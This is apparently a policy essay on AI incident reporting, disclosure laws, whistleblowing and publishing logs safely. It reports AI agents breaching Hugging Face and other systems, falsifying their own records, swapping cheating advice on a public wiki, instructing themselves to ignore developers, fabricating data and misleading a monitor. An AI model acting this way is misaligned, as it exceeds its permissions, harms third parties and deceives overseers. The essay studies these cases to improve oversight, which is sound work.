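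The policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Someone who reports misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of safety rules, should hear back within two business days and get an update within 30 days. An investigator then interviews people and gathers documents.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns, such as a gap in red-teaming, in ordinary discussion first. If they escalate a concern, the compliance team and relevant specialists check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. This review is not a formal investigation and has no deadline. The reviewers can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. The person who raised it learns when the review has ended, but may not be satisfied with the result.

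The lighter process is reasonable because researchers often disagree about safety, and not every disagreement needs an investigator. But if a researcher had heard on 27 June that the on-call staff were letting the ExploitGym run continue, and had thought this was a mistake, their report would have counted as a safety concern because no one had broken a rule on purpose. The breach began two weeks later, and the policy didn't require an answer by then. OpenAI should set a deadline for answering concerns about activity that is still going on, or give any researcher the right to call the person who can pause it.

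Embedded evaluators give staff someone else to take concerns to. OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including the press, as misconduct, although its policy notes that EU law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances. Anthropic employees can raise a concern with the METR team without leaking, because the company has told staff to share information with the team. This works only if staff trust METR not to identify them accidentally in what it publishes.

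The furniture shop would find it much harder to offer anonymity. If only three people understand the refund agent, the managing director will guess who wrote the note. The shop could instead give its staff the name of someone outside, perhaps its accountant, who already has a reason to look at the refunds and can raise the matter with the owners.

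## Reporting rules and what companies have disclosed

Outsiders learn of a concern that staff raise inside a company only if the company discloses it, the law requires it to, or someone else finds out. In 2026 the law rarely required disclosure. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report an agent that breaks out of its test environment, and that no such breakout had clearly met the threshold for reporting under state law.

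Companies therefore mostly chose whom to tell and when. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

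### Whom companies must tell, and how fast

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 100 trillion trillion calculations. Under the law's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

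The law counts four kinds of event as critical. The first two are losing control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights, but only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

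In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also reports a two-day limit for the most severe incidents.

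New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act uses key definitions from California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a similar law with the same deadline and effective date.

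| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for the breach, 15 for the other harms, from when the developer becomes aware; 2 for the most severe cases | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Nothing, unless the developer or an authority chooses to publish |
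| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's yearly reports |
| OpenAI's voluntary scheme | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 business days if ready, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases | The public | A report on each case |

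The legal deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or decides that it has had one. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, describes New York's 72-hour limit as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Even if the law had covered the false tip in Philadelphia, though, the limit could have cut only about six of the 81 days. A short deadline also gives a company a reason to put off deciding what happened.

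### Reports the public cannot request

Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law. The state may share them with its legislature, the governor, the federal government or other agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The public can also file reports through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers use the same portal to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

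From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines incidents and removes names. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California politics, notes that the public will not learn which models posed the threat. Competitors may well guess, because there are so few frontier developers. A bigger problem is that the first report could be almost empty. If Fischer and Presta are right that no breakout clearly met the threshold, developers had no clear duty to report any of 2026's best-known incidents.

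Officials who read the confidential reports could still notice the same weakness at two companies before either company did, but only if someone reports the incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach

California officials said that what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. This fits the law's definition, since the agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The incident comes closest to the fourth category, because METR found that some agents had falsified part of their own records, but OpenAI could argue that this did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

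A repeat in 2027 would probably fall below New York's threshold too. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that private parties cannot sue under the New York act, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the act to force an account of what happened.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that it also covers cybersecurity breaches. The code explicitly includes such breaches, so a company that has signed it would find it awkward to argue that this one did not count.

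An incident below the reporting threshold can still lead to an investigation. According to The Next Web, 15 US states demanded that evidence be kept, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. But without a mandatory report, investigators start with what the company chose to publish.

### How the wiki posts came to light

The agents that posted on public wikis are a harder test for reporting rules, because they did little measurable damage. OpenAI had given them ordinary web-search tasks, but they used DSEwiki, the dormant German site, to share answers and advice on cheating. A moderator spotted them in June and began deleting pages, and the agents posted backups in response. The posts stopped on 22 June, a day after OpenAI's staff apparently found them.

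Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, lists several opportunities OpenAI had that summer to mention the wiki incident, and calls its failure to do so a cover-up. OpenAI's 26 August technical report on the Hugging Face breach didn't mention the wiki. METR's investigation covered a period that began on 26 June, four days after the posts had stopped. On 31 August OpenAI answered a letter from members of Congress, again without mentioning the wiki, although Mowshowitz thinks one of their questions clearly covered such cases.

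Outside researchers calling themselves the Nightingale Collective published the story on 4 September. SiliconANGLE reports that Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found that agents had posted under more than 3,700 names. About half the account names referred to OpenAI, which made those accounts unusually easy to trace. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone, but that denial does not cover executives.

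OpenAI acknowledged the posts on 5 September but did not say when it had learned of them. It said it had handled them as research, whereas the Hugging Face breach had gone through its security process, which led to disclosure within a day. OpenAI also said that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define one.

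The Next Web objects that OpenAI had already signed a standard, the EU code, but accepts that the wiki fits none of the code's categories cleanly. OpenAI was right that the rules had a gap, but that is a weak excuse for its silence, because no rule prevented it from telling the wiki's moderator in June whose agents were filling the site. In September the company said it was still notifying people its models had affected in less significant ways.

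OpenAI sent the EU a report on the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had told a regulator in confidence but not the public or Congress. If it arrived later, outside researchers had already made the matter public.

Volunteers continued searching for other sites without OpenAI, which had acknowledged only the German wiki. By 10 September they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these sites had only a few posts, and many of the finds had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company.

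### What OpenAI changed

On 16 September OpenAI published its scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then place it on one of the three tracks. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case can take it to senior leaders if the reviewers decide against disclosure.

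OpenAI released six reports on the same day:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages. They appeared in the summaries it used to continue long tasks, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looked for other people's leaked access keys and, when it couldn't find the company earnings it had been asked for, made them up.
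- On two occasions models uploaded task material to public file-sharing sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public sites, although their instructions limited them to local files.

Probably no current law would have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents, so the public has already learned more through the scheme than it would have through the laws. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the last six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. Both can be true if OpenAI's staff discovered the October upload months after it happened. In that case, the scheme's six or 12 business days would be a small part of the total delay.

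Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki posts. Under the new deadlines, six business days from 22 June would have ended on 30 June, and 12 would have ended around 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI says complex cases involving third parties will generally take the slower track. The wiki belonged to a third party, so OpenAI could have followed its own scheme and still said nothing until August. A public notice would have helped mainly by alerting OpenAI's own security staff, and a colleague could have done that by email.

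The scheme's main weakness is that OpenAI decides what to disclose, and outsiders can't see what it rejected. OpenAI could partly fix this by publishing the total number of cases flagged. If employees flag 40 cases in a quarter and OpenAI reports six, readers should at least know that it left out 34 and roughly why.

### GovAI's proposals

Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not cover events like these and that lawmakers should expand them. GovAI's brief makes seven proposals for expanding them. Two would extend mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Under these changes, OpenAI would have had to report most of the cases it disclosed in September, depending on how lawmakers defined a near-miss.

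GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, likened the investigation OpenAI allowed after the Hugging Face breach to a plane crash inquiry that starts after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such a case needs dozens of independent people with as much time and access as they need. Wildeford's comparison is too harsh on METR, which still learned a lot about the agents, but a legal duty could have put OpenAI's safeguards and response within the investigation's scope.

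Investigators also need evidence, so GovAI recommends that the rules specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. The preservation rule should come first because it costs little and nobody can recover a deleted transcript, while lawmakers can decide later who investigates. Tracing matters most to outsiders such as the wiki's moderator, who can read what an agent wrote but often can't tell whom to contact.

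The last two proposals concern what happens after a report. Developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they carried them out, and other developers would learn the lessons. GovAI also proposes that governments pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Starting with a pilot is sensible because a badly drafted safe harbour could let a company escape liability by reporting what it did.

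### What aviation suggests about the objections

Companies know that plaintiffs can use a frank report against them, so their lawyers will edit reports to make them less frank. Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century, since an accident showed the danger of keeping a warning inside one company.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding about when it could descend. All 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

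Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA cannot punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing a report. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, waives the penalty for people who broke a rule unintentionally if they reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are not protected. Separately, US law bars official accident investigators' reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts remain available to both sides.

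Protecting people who report incidents seems to produce more reports. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential, and protected the controllers from punishment for what they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The new duty to report may explain part of the rise, and more reports don't prove that flying became safer. But controllers had clearly been reporting only a small fraction of the incidents they saw.

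AI companies could not copy this system directly. A pilot is one of hundreds of thousands and can hope to stay anonymous, but a report about a swarm of very capable agents could come from only a few companies. Pilots fear losing their licence, while a company may fear a lawsuit that would cost it far more than any fine. The nearest equivalent to the pilot is an employee, such as a researcher who saw the wiki posts in June. Employees could report to a body that, like NASA in aviation, has no power over their company. A safe harbour for companies should follow aviation's example and cover near-misses but not completed break-ins. That would have given OpenAI a reason to report the message board its staff saw in May, but no protection for what happened at Hugging Face.

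Outsiders who find problems also need protection. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* describes a proposal by more than 30 researchers that AI companies give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly.

Another objection is that low thresholds would produce more reports than the recipient could handle. This could happen, since AI companies and researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in September. But NASA's system handles roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year by having experts screen them and analyse only some in full. If AI developers sent 30,000 reports a year and each took ten minutes to screen, the screening would take 5,000 hours, about a year's work for three people. Analysing the serious ones would take many more people. Developers could also group repeated failures of the same kind into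 one report. If a regulator received too many reports, it could raise its threshold. Too high a threshold is harder to detect, because a regulator that receives almost no reports can't tell whether the threshold is the reason or nothing has happened.

The objection that others cannot learn from confidential reports is right about California's current design. United's warning to its own pilots was a confidential report, and it did not help TWA's pilots. NASA keeps the reporter's identity secret but publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database and discusses others in a newsletter. A yearly summary of totals is a poor substitute, because another developer could not act on the information that the state had received four reports. It could check its own systems after reading "agents in separate tests used a shared software store to exchange messages", even without knowing whose agents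 they were.

### Open models and ordinary businesses

All of these proposals would still leave out many AI systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that laws based on model size miss the risks from agents and from open models, which anyone can download and run. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They would instead base the rules on how independently a system acts, where an organisation uses it and what tools it has.

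The furniture shop's agent moves money without supervision, but no rule in the table requires the shop to report the armchair case. The supplier may see the fault if the shop rents its model, but the developer sees nothing if the shop runs an open model on its own computers. New York's law partly allows for this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that a developer reporting on a model that an unconnected party has modified may describe the limits of its knowledge. This is fair to the developer, but the information is still missing, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to span the whole supply chain, from the developer to the business that uses the model.

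They also warn that more reports will not help much unless their quality improves. No standards exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards, and training by reward can encourage models to mislead the people who investigate them. They think the New York law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports easier to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

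Their criticism is persuasive, but extending the same duties to every business would make the volume problem much worse. If 100,000 shops each reported one bad refund a month, the state would receive 1.2 million reports a year, about 12 times what NASA handles. It would be better for shops to report small faults to their suppliers. A supplier could recognise the same fault across many customers and file one report. Users of open models have no supplier to do this, so a public body would have to offer them a short form.

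## Publishing logs: evidence of benefit and of harm

Most incident reports are summaries written by the organisation whose system failed. Readers who doubt a summary may want the logs behind it, but logs can contain customers' secrets, working passwords and enough detail to repeat an attack. An organisation has several options between publishing nothing and publishing the full logs.

| Form of release | What an outsider can check | What can leak |
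|---|---|---|
| Counts and rates | Whether the figures add up and how they change | Little, unless some groups are very small |
| A register of systems or incidents | What the organisation admits to running or to having got wrong, and who is responsible | Which systems an attacker might try; who was involved in an unusual incident |
| Redacted excerpts | What happened in the chosen passages | Details the redactors missed, and clues in what they left |
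| Full transcripts | Nearly everything in the record, including what staff overlooked | Personal details, passwords, methods of attack |
| Access for vetted researchers | Only what the researchers publish, though they can check the records themselves | Whatever a careless researcher, or a thief with the researcher's password, copies |

An organisation that publishes excerpts chooses which ones readers see, and careful redaction can't fix that weakness. A recent example involves court papers rather than logs. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published quotations from 20 briefs in its copyright dispute with *The New York Times*. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that all 20 backed OpenAI's side and that the company did not say how many briefs there were. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows such cases, counted 51. Anyone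 can look up the others in the court's files, but the public can't check excerpts against private logs. An organisation that publishes excerpts should therefore say how many transcripts it chose from and how it chose them.

Vetted access keeps the records out of public view, but users may still object to strangers reading them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026 in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Whatever the court decides, companies should tell customers beforehand who may read what they write.

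### What public registers and databases have shown

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a large platform that removes or restricts a post must tell the user why, and the European Commission publishes these statements of reasons in a database. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), each statement must cover the content, the restriction, whether software was involved, and whether the post was illegal or broke the platform's own terms. *Automated Transparency* (2024) notes that earlier transparency reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more.

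*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyses the database's first 100 days. Eight social media platforms had submitted 353 million statements, just under a quarter of the total, and all but one of the 17 platforms that the EU first designated had submitted something. The paper compares the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and finds many inconsistencies, with X the least consistent. Outsiders could not have made that comparison when the platforms published only totals.

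Each record contains little detail, however. The researchers looked at a few days' worth of the free-text explanations, judged them uninformative for their questions, and left them out. The posts are missing too, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the database has to exclude personal data. An outsider can therefore find that one platform removes posts faster than another, but can't judge whether a particular removal was right.

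Governments have also begun to list the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers in 2020. Auditors and legislators have mostly used such lists to find what is missing. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office examined the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15. In Britain, where central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Even a poor register is useful if people know which bodies must report to it, because they can then see the gaps.

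A register entry rarely shows whether a system treats people fairly. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* analysed a model that Rotterdam had used to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. They could show this because they had obtained the model and its training data, which no register contains. The case is evidence that this kind of access reveals problems. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, so publishing the findings can't be credited with ending its use.

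The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news stories, can't include incidents that nobody has noticed or disclosed. It could not have included the January break-in, for example, before Anthropic found it in August. Stanford University's AI Index used the database to report 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Some of that rise may come from wider use of AI or from more journalists looking for incidents. The database is therefore more useful for finding examples of failures than for counting them. The furniture shop could look through it for failures by other companies' customer service agents before deciding what to test.

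### What people tell a search box or a chatbot

In August 2006 AOL, then a large internet provider, released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for use in research. It had replaced each customer's name with a number. Within days, *New York Times* reporters worked out that one number belonged to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file and apologised, but others had already copied it.

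Chatbot conversations can reveal more, because people explain their circumstances and paste in documents. In 2024 Mireshghallah and colleagues studied a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. They found identifying details even in translation requests (48%) and code-editing requests (16%). They also found detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug use, which software that looks for names and addresses would miss. A pasted letter may also identify its sender or a third person, and the user can't consent on their behalf.

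Even users' consent to share their own words may not be informed. In July 2025 *Fast Company* reported that about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations were turning up in Google searches. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box that let search engines find them, though many probably didn't realise what this meant. OpenAI quickly withdrew the option and worked to get the pages removed from search results. By then a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations, and OpenAI, like AOL, could take down only its own copy.

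### Why removing names is not enough

Details that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that a postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to single out about 87% of Americans. In a conversation, the combination might be a job, a town and an unusual illness. Until recently, someone had to search for hours to find the match, which protected most people in practice.

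AI agents have made it cheap to search for the identities of people in published records. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to mention published work and had an AI agent search the web for it. The agent found the right publication for six of them. Some were dissertations, which have only one author, so the match pointed to a single person. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents, so one attempt on each of the 1,250 interviews would cost less than $625.

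Li reported this to Anthropic the day after the release. The company answered that participants had consented to publication of their raw transcripts, and that the redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A participant could easily have taken that as a promise of anonymity.

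In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) linked pseudonymous users of the discussion site Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. Their method also identified nine of 33 scientists in Anthropic's collection.

Outsiders don't know who gave the real interviews, so Wen and Li generated 822 artificial ones about real people with public web pages. The best AI systems named the right person in nearly half of these. When those systems expressed high confidence, they were right about 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could discard the doubtful guesses. In the 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The people behind the artificial interviews were probably easier to find because they had all described themselves online. Even a 3.4% rate would identify many people if a company published millions of conversations.

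Wen and Li also tested defences on a sample of transcripts that the systems could identify. After software had masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one system still identified 85.3% of the transcripts. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones halved the systems' average accuracy. This replacement may suit a study of how people use AI, but it suits an incident record poorly because readers can no longer tell which facts are real.

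Statistics are safer because they don't contain anyone's words. They can still identify people in very small groups, so publishers often set a minimum group size. The US Medicare agency, for example, does not allow counts of one to ten in published tables. If the shop lists complaints by town, it could hide every number below ten. But if the total is 412, the visible towns add up to 409 and only one town is hidden, readers can work out that the hidden town had three complaints. To prevent this, the shop could also hide a second town's number or round the total.

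Unusual characteristics can also identify people. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), which built a test for linking chatbot conversations to their authors, kept only English conversations because other languages were so rare that the language alone could identify the author. A company publishing statistics could combine rare languages into one group. But a minimum group size doesn't help if everyone in the group has the same secret. For example, "All 12 claimants from this street had debts" reveals that each of them had debts.

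### Twenty million conversations in court

The dispute over ChatGPT's logs shows how hard it is to protect users while keeping the records useful. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and later sought logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing them. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the *Times* and other publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and that OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) proposed instead to search the logs and hand over only those that seemed relevant. The court ordered it to hand over all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026.

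These conversations went to the publishers' lawyers and experts, not the public. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes tight controls to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant material. The order was still a serious matter for users, who had no part in the lawsuit.

The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) gives the publishers' account of what happened next. On 15 December 2025, OpenAI produced the logs with more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called them "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the sample because it had deleted some conversations and made errors in processing others. They say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news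 online.

The logs narrowed one factual disagreement. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates for the publishers' own articles. The two sides now disagree mainly about what such figures mean and whether the sample was fair.

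Because there were only 24 matches, almost all the other conversations could have stayed private if OpenAI had searched the logs itself, as it proposed. But the publishers accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the court that it couldn't search its logs for their content, so they had little reason to rely on its searches. An expert both sides trusted could have run the searches on OpenAI's premises. That would have exposed far fewer people's conversations, though the publishers would have needed a way to check that the expert had the complete logs.

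The case is still open. In October 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep conversations it would otherwise delete. But in March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. The publishers requested penalties in July, as O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports, and the request was still pending in September. At the start of November, Rijo reported that both sides were awaiting a ruling on whether the copying was lawful. Stein has since allowed further arguments on ChatGPT's answers until 18 December.

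### What a log can teach an attacker

A transcript of a break-in describes a weakness that others can exploit until someone repairs it. This was part of the reason Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations whose systems Claude had entered. Attackers who know an organisation's name know where to look, even without the technical steps.

Transcripts can also contain passwords and access keys, including any that OpenAI's agents printed after reading the company's stored secrets in July. Organisations are often slow to cancel leaked keys. GitGuardian, a security company that sells tools to find them, reported in 2025 that 70% of the secrets it had found in public code repositories in 2022 still worked. An organisation should therefore cancel every key that appears in a log, in case the redaction software misses one, and then redact the keys before releasing anything.

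Published logs can also help people or agents avoid detection. If the shop published every session its monitor had flagged, along with similar ones it hadn't, a patient fraudster could work out where the monitor's limit was. AI agents may also read such material. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, read a paper about their test. Future models may learn from published transcripts in their training data.

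Other defenders still need to know what went wrong. Anthropic disclosed that a model's written reasoning had misled its monitor, and anyone who runs a similar monitor can test it for the same failure without the exact words that misled Anthropic's. A short description of the failure and the repair will often help them more than a million-word transcript.

### Delay, and what it can hide

Software security has long used a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later, usually after a repair. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies this practice to flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. An engineer reviews each report before it goes out, including those written by an automated system. OpenAI normally publishes only with the maker's consent. Exceptions include cases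 where attackers are already using the flaw, the maker doesn't respond, or the law requires disclosure.

OpenAI does not commit to a strict timetable for publishing the security flaws it finds. Google's Project Zero, a security research team, normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. In 2025 it also began a trial in which it publicly names the maker and product within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. A fixed date puts pressure on slow makers, while OpenAI's approach allows for fixes that really do take longer. For AI incidents, a fixed date with a short list of exceptions seems better, because the organisation that decides on the delay is often the one at fault.

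An organisation can also use security as an excuse to hide its own mistakes. After Anthropic's summer incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar released a letter in which members of Congress called the company's unwillingness to provide information they had requested "deeply concerning". They asked for a complete timeline and METR's full findings, and asked by what date Anthropic would publish them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had a good reason to withhold the information, just as they couldn't with the redactions in METR's assessment.

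An organisation can decide which facts to withhold by asking what an attacker could do with each one. An attacker can use the name of an unrepaired product, but almost never the date on which staff first saw a warning, the number of days before they acted or the seniority of whoever decided to continue. The organisation can usually publish those details at once, even though they may be the most embarrassing in the record. For anything else it withholds, it should give a reason and an end date. If the reason is an unrepaired weakness, it no longer applies after the repair. An outside evaluator could judge the other reasons.

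### Proving that nobody changed a record

An organisation can use a hash function to keep its logs private and still prove later that nobody has altered them. The function turns any file into a short value, typically 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same value, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a value.

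The shop could combine the hashes of eight refund records in a tree, a method that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979:

| Level | Hashes | What the shop puts into each |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 | One record |
| Second | H12, H34, H56, H78 | Two neighbouring hashes from the bottom level, such as H3 and H4 |
| Third | H1234, H5678 | Two neighbouring hashes from the second level |
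| Top | The root | H1234 and H5678 |

The shop publishes only the root, in a place where it can't later edit it, such as a newspaper. If someone then alters record 3, H3 changes, and so do H34, H1234 and the root. The published root therefore commits the shop to all eight records.

Months later, a customer disputes record 3. The shop gives her that record and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. She hashes the record to get H3, then combines H3 with H4 to get H34. Combining H12 with H34 gives her H1234, and combining that with H5678 gives her the root. If it matches the root printed in the newspaper, her record is the one the shop committed to, and she has checked this without seeing the other seven.

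Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to each proof. With a million records, each proof needs 20 hashes, and with the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wide search, each would need 29. Because the shop's records are short and predictable, someone who holds H4 could hash every likely combination of order number and amount until one matched. The shop should prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

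The proof shows that the record hasn't changed since the shop published the root. It doesn't show that the shop included every record or that this record was true to begin with.

Logs have had both problems, missing entries and false ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking dangerous material on the platforms where outside workers rated its models. The same setting also switched off logging, so flagged exchanges never reached the people who should have reviewed them. A hash tree of the review log would have passed every check even though those exchanges were missing. A hash tree also would not have exposed the entries that some of OpenAI's agents falsified.

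The shop can reduce the first problem by publishing the number of records along with the root, so that an auditor can compare it with the number of payments at the bank. It should also publish a new root every day, which leaves little time to alter a record before the root is published. In the *Times* case, a root for the original 20 million conversations would have let the publishers check that the ones OpenAI didn't replace were unchanged, but it could not have restored the ones OpenAI deleted.

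### Choosing what to release

An organisation can decide what to publish by answering five questions in order:

1. What should the release let an outsider find out?
2. Could anyone recognise a person in it, including with the help of an AI agent that searches the web?
3. Does it reveal a weakness, a password or a gap in monitoring that someone could still exploit?
4. What is the least revealing form that serves the purpose?
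5. When will the organisation release more?

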